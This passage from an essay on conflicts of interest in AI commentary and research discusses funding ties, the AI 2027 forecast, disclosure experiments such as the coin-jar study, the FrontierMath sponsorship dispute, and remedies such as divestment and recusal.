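Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also warns that the budgets of the labs' independent critics now depend on the labs' valuations. If AI stopped improving, share prices and the need for scrutiny might fall together, which would do little harm. But a market panic or a serious accident could cut the budgets just when outsiders most needed to investigate. The field has suddenly lost a major funder before, the FTX Future Fund. Money from Anthropic shares is safer in one respect. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a donor adviser argues that even if the shares crashed, nobody would have grounds to claw back donations that employees had made from equity they earned legitimately.

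### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In one ending, the United States and China race and humanity loses control, and in the other, the leading American lab slows down in time. Kokotajlo had become known for refusing OpenAI's exit terms, but his accurate forecast from 2021 gave readers a better reason to trust him on this subject. One of his co-authors, Scott Alexander, already had a large following as a blogger.

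The scenario, published by a small nonprofit, reached Vice President JD Vance within two months. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance worried that China might not pause too. There is no public evidence that the scenario changed his policy, and a reader could even take its race with China as a reason to go faster. In December the administration moved to challenge state AI laws, which most people who fear losing control of AI did not want.

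The title *AI 2027* caused confusion. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the key developments, but someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the developments would probably come after 2028. Late in 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was around 2030. In November 2026 the group moved its forecast earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

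The group deserves credit for announcing the later dates as well as the earlier ones, since the 2025 revision invited ridicule and made the warning less urgent. The original scenario also looks much better at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier. But an official who read it only once, in the spring of 2025, will have missed both revisions. The group has no shares to promote, but it depends on donations and public attention, so, like a newsletter writer, it has a reason to be dramatic.

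### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Some researchers object that stories like this draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of superintelligence also helps the companies by making their products sound powerful and moving the discussion away from what those products do now.

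Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 participants headlines about the catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

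This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only so many AI reporters. The effect on funding is harder to judge. A foundation that spends $1 billion on the risk of losing control of AI isn't spending it on biased hiring software, but it might not have funded that work anyway, and Berger says his organisation looks for problems that others neglect. Funding for the two kinds of problem can also grow together. Alongside its spending on safety, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, although researchers who take that money will be studying harms caused by their funder's own products.

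## What disclosure achieves and what else can be done

Researchers who take Anthropic's money to study AI's effects on jobs will probably disclose it in their papers. Disclosure is the usual first response to a conflict of interest, partly because nobody has to give anything up. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some require nothing else.

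Disclosure should work in two ways. An audience that knows about an adviser's interest can discount the advice. An adviser who expects this has a reason to avoid the conflict, or at least to slant the advice less so that people keep listening. But to discount advice correctly, an audience has to estimate how far the interest has slanted it and adjust by that amount. Experiments suggest that people do this badly.

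### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon students, acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. A guess within 50 cents earned the estimator $5, and a guess off by more than $5 earned nothing.

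In one of the three conditions, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of these, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the conflict, while estimators in the other got no warning. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
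|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth. Their suggestions were $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4, and they ended up less accurate than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict.

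The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar and the inflated advice cancelled this out. But individual guesses were more scattered, and each estimator's earnings depended only on their own guess. The increase in error was statistically clear, while the drop in estimators' earnings was borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time.

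A second experiment removed some of these quirks. Its 261 participants either estimated the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh or advised those who did. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested an average price of about $204,500 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after a warning, but they earned less than estimators who had received no warning.

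### Why a warning can backfire

Cain and his co-authors proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing. Some expect the audience to discount their advice, so they inflate it in advance. Others feel that misleading people is more acceptable once they have been warned, which Cain and his co-authors call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both ideas. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, most of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared obvious exaggeration would fail. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, because participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first.

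Audiences have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the true values, such as the population of the United States (281 million at the time). They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that its source wanted a low answer, that it was random, or, in vague boilerplate, that its source may have had a motive. The figure strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. A forecast of the year in which AI will overtake human experts is also a number that is hard to check, so it may still influence readers who know that it came from an investor.

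Disclosure can also put social pressure on the person receiving advice. In another experiment, advisers earned a prize only if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people followed the advice if the conflict was not disclosed, compared with 81% if it was. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when the information came secretly from a third party, or when people could choose in private or take time before deciding.

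Someone reading a newsletter at home is under little of this pressure, but a donor is under much more when a friend discloses an interest and then recommends a grant over dinner. Such friendships are common in AI safety.

These were small-stakes games between strangers, whereas a professional adviser has a reputation to protect. Some experiments have found that disclosure helps, especially with repeated feedback or penalties for biased advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that these favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In AI, where honest experts' forecasts differ by decades, it is seldom clear that anyone is lying.

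### When the adviser can refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers choose whether to avoid it. Participants estimated how many dots in a large grid were filled in, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure again made advice more biased, from an average of 29 dots too high without disclosure to 92 too high with it.

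The results reversed when advisers could choose between being paid for accuracy and being paid more for a large overestimate. Without disclosure, 63% took the deal that rewarded overestimates, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of people who got within ten dots of the answer rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who accepted the conflict of interest gave similarly slanted advice whether or not they had to disclose it, so disclosure helped mainly because more advisers turned the conflict down.

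In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when nobody would disclose it and 16% when disclosure was compulsory. Voluntary disclosure did almost as well, at 23%, but the experimenters told the person being advised whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Real readers get no such notice, so they can't tell whether a newsletter writer who discloses nothing owns AI shares.

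This suggests that disclosure rules for AI commentary do the most good before someone acquires an interest. A commentator who must report every purchase of AI shares may decide not to buy any. The rules can do much less about interests that people can't reasonably drop, such as Karnofsky's marriage, or that come with the job, such as a lab researcher's salary.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, the research group that three of Mechanize's founders came from, announced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. To prevent leaks, they signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Press coverage said the problems were secret so that AI companies could not train on them.

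On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. On the same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change. Many contributors still had not heard about OpenAI's support after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

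Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch and co-founded Mechanize that spring, apologised in the comments. He said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, but not systematically and without naming the lab. He also said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems.

Epoch AI's later statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, described a narrower restriction. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The agreement had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it does not explain why many of them heard nothing about a sponsor.

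OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and the solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch was still finishing this set in January, so it could not yet check OpenAI's score independently.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Readers urged Epoch to get this in writing, but one contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that the company could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score.

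Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. The economist Paul Romer found this naive. He argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a company racing to dominate a market can gain from a lie that lasts just long enough to put it ahead. He also dismissed the holdout set, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the 50 questions. Romer showed that OpenAI could have cheated and might have gained from it, which is a good reason to want a better test, but he had no evidence that it did cheat.

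With earlier disclosure, readers would have known that OpenAI had tested its own model on problems it already owned, though not whether 25% was the right figure. The mathematicians could also have decided whether to take part. Some may have thought they were helping outsiders notice dangerous abilities, and might have refused to help a lab measure its progress. Neither the coin-jar experiment nor the dot experiments tested this use of disclosure.

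Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they began. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. Readers can therefore work out that Coefficient Giving provided about $48 million of the $50 million listed, which a general thank-you to donors would not have shown.

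The same page lists Epoch's projects with AI companies, including Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, but it gives no amounts for either. Someone deciding how much to trust an Epoch test of an OpenAI model would probably want those figures more than the size of a foundation's grant.

Disclosing the funding also did nothing to correct errors in the problems. In June 2026 Epoch fixed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%) because of errors. In 2025 it had said it could not share OpenAI's problems with anyone else without the company's written permission, a restriction that limits how many outsiders can look for mistakes.

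### Five authors and their companies

In September 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted governments to have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. They also called for more research, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harms.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that another paper did not disclose ties between five of its seventeen authors and for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four were co-founders: Fei-Fei Li of World Labs, Gaël Varoquaux of :probabl, Percy Liang of Together.ai, and Ion Stoica of Databricks and Anyscale. All of these companies could gain or lose from AI regulation.

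The original version of the paper had no note about outside affiliations. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" besides their university posts and that the paper gave their personal views. It was about as informative as the boilerplate in the anchoring experiment, because it named no authors or companies. A legislator who read it would have learned only that some of the seventeen authors also worked for somebody else.

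Casper and colleagues were right that readers should have had this information, but their phrase "conveniently hidden" goes further than their evidence, because the positions were mostly public and nothing shows why the paper left them out. It is also unclear how the ties would have influenced the paper. AI companies might welcome a high standard of evidence for new laws, but many would be less keen on the paper's call for transparency about how they design their models. The critics were taking part in the same political argument, since they wanted governments to pass rules for gathering evidence immediately.

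An expanded version of the argument appeared in a leading scientific journal in July 2025, and this time the acknowledgements disclosed company ties, including Li's position at World Labs and Stoica's as executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale. They also listed ties outside the original five, such as one author's part-time job at Meta and another's consultancy for Nvidia. The change was probably made because journals ask for this information, whereas people who post a policy paper on a website can decide for themselves whether to include it. The new version also recommended that outside testers of AI models say whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to publish bad results, information that would have helped FrontierMath's first readers.

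### Which rules apply to whom

Disclosure rules generally depend on where someone publishes or what they sell. Two people could make the same argument about AI, and only the one who submitted it to a journal might have to disclose their shares.

| Setting | What people must disclose | What usually falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals | Funding and related financial ties, often from the past three years | What the authors say elsewhere |
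| NeurIPS, a major AI conference | Funding for the paper and related financial interests | Blog posts and interviews about the paper |
| arXiv, the main preprint server for AI | No general statement of interests | Most ties, unless authors volunteer them |
| Product endorsements in the US | A connection to the seller that the audience would not expect | Most opinions about AI policy and forecasts |
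| Investment advisers in the US | Conflicts of interest, to their clients | Readers and listeners who are not clients |

Journals rely heavily on authors to report their own ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe disclosure norms in research on technology companies as lenient. Their later study of leading journals found that, of the articles with a tie that the rules would cover, fewer than half disclosed it.

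The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides cover advertising, including on podcasts and social media. If an AI company pays a podcaster to recommend its chatbot, the podcaster should say so. But the guides were not written for a podcaster who owns shares in the company and argues against a safety law, because that argument is an opinion about policy.

US law also requires investment advisers to tell clients about their conflicts of interest. The legal definition of an adviser excludes genuine newsletters that give everyone the same general advice, and the Supreme Court ruled for a newsletter publisher on this point in 1985. Publishers, like everyone else, still may not commit securities fraud, and anyone a company pays to promote its shares must disclose the payment. But a commentator who buys AI shares with their own money and sincerely predicts a boom usually has no legal duty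 to disclose those shares. Aschenbrenner's duties as a fund manager were to the fund and its investors, so they did not require him to mention the fund to everyone who read his essay.

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, takes a stricter approach. Its experts have full control of the content and, according to a published description of the process, are not affiliated with industry. Such a policy needs a clear definition of affiliation, because a professor who has co-founded a company can still sign with a university address, as the 2024 policy paper showed.

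Most newsletters, podcasts and forum posts have only the disclosure rules that their authors or hosts choose. Forums at least let readers respond publicly. A LessWrong post made OpenAI's role in FrontierMath widely known, and commenters extracted details that Epoch had not published. But readers are unlikely to ask about an interest they have no reason to suspect.

### Stronger remedies and their costs

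Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people deserve to know about conflicts of interest, but that disclosure should not replace efforts to remove them. The alternatives to disclosure prevent more problems, though they also cost more.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Surprise, and some avoidable conflicts | The interest and any bias | Privacy, and possibly bolder exaggeration |
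| Recusal | Taking part in particular decisions | Informal influence and inside information | The decision loses an expert |
| Divestment | Profit or loss from the holding | Friendships, reputation and hopes of a future job | Tax, lost gains and candidates who refuse |
| Cooling-off period | Immediate use of contacts and inside information | Any deal or understanding that outlasts it | Lost income, and skills that go out of date |
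| Independent funding | Dependence on the company under study | Dependence on the new funder | Donors' money, and perhaps less access to data |

Recusal works poorly in jobs like Clifford's at ARIA, where the conflict could come up constantly. Hogarth removed a financial interest by selling his Anthropic shares, whereas Sacks's waivers only allowed Sacks to keep his own interests. But divestment can be expensive. Someone who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe around $240,000 in US federal tax, and would miss any later rise in the price. Full-time officials in the US executive branch can sometimes postpone that tax, but this option isn't available to commentators who sell shares to be more independent.

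These costs discourage some of the people a government most needs. Suppose a government institute needs 20 people who have trained large AI models, and 50 suitable candidates would accept the salary. If 35 of them own shares in a lab and 25 of those refuse to sell, the institute has 25 candidates left. It can still fill the jobs, though perhaps not with its first choices. If it had started with only 25 candidates and the same proportion had refused to sell, it would have 12 or 13 left, too few to fill the jobs. A strict rule is therefore easier to defend when experts are plentiful. If they are scarce, the institute might hire someone with shares to explain how models work and let people without shares decide whether a model passes.

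A cooling-off period, such as Sunak's two-year ban on lobbying, works best against political connections because they fade quickly. But AI also changes quickly, so someone who sits out for two years may return with outdated technical knowledge.

Independent funding might have prevented the FrontierMath dispute. A LessWrong reader roughly estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. A foundation could have paid without asking to own the problems, but Epoch would then have depended even more on foundations, which already supply most of its donations.

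An audience can also protect itself by getting a second opinion. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. This worked only when people had both opinions at the same time and knew which adviser had the conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A legislative committee could meet at least the first two conditions by hearing from a lab employee and an independent expert in the same session. It could also wait a few days before deciding. Finding an expert on advanced AI with no ties to the industry or its critics would be harder.

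### A disclosure a commentator could publish

A useful disclosure gives the size, direction and date of each interest. Size shows whether the interest is large enough to matter. Direction shows which conclusions would benefit the author, so readers do not have to guess. Dates show whether an interest is current and whether it began before or after the author took a position. An invented newsletter writer who once worked at a lab might put this above an article opposing compulsory audits of AI models:

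> These are my interests on 1 December 2026. I worked at Anthropic from March 2023 to June 2025. I still own shares in it worth about $400,000, roughly half of my savings, and I can't sell them until May 2027. I would gain if investors became more optimistic about AI, and I would probably lose if a new law slowed the company down. This newsletter earned $90,000 in the past year, which is most of my income. Many subscribers joined after I wrote about the dangers of AI in 2025, so I could lose money by becoming more reassuring. In September 2026 I received $30,000 from a foundation to write a report on AI audits. Its main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The foundation did not see the report before I published it, but I hope to apply for another grant in 2027. My sister has worked at OpenAI since January 2026 and owns shares in it, but I don't know how many. I have promised Anthropic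 not to discuss its unreleased models, but I am free to criticise the company. My shares give me a reason to oppose the audits in this article, and my subscribers give me a reason to support them. Below I link to the best case for audits I could find, by someone with no money in AI. I will not buy or sell shares in any AI company within 30 days of writing about it.

If Anthropic's share price halved, this writer would lose $200,000, more than two years of newsletter income. Readers can work that out from the figures, but not from a standard disclaimer that the author "may hold positions in companies mentioned". Writers who want more privacy could give ranges, as US officials do on their financial disclosure forms. Readers would learn nearly as much from a range of $250,000 to $500,000.

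The anchoring experiment suggests that even these details might not help readers discount the article correctly. The link to an opposing view gives them something to compare it with, and the promise not to trade rules out a quick profit from the article. The dot experiments suggest that disclosure may change the writer's behaviour more than it helps the reader. Someone who has to disclose $400,000 of Anthropic shares above every article might decide to sell them in May.
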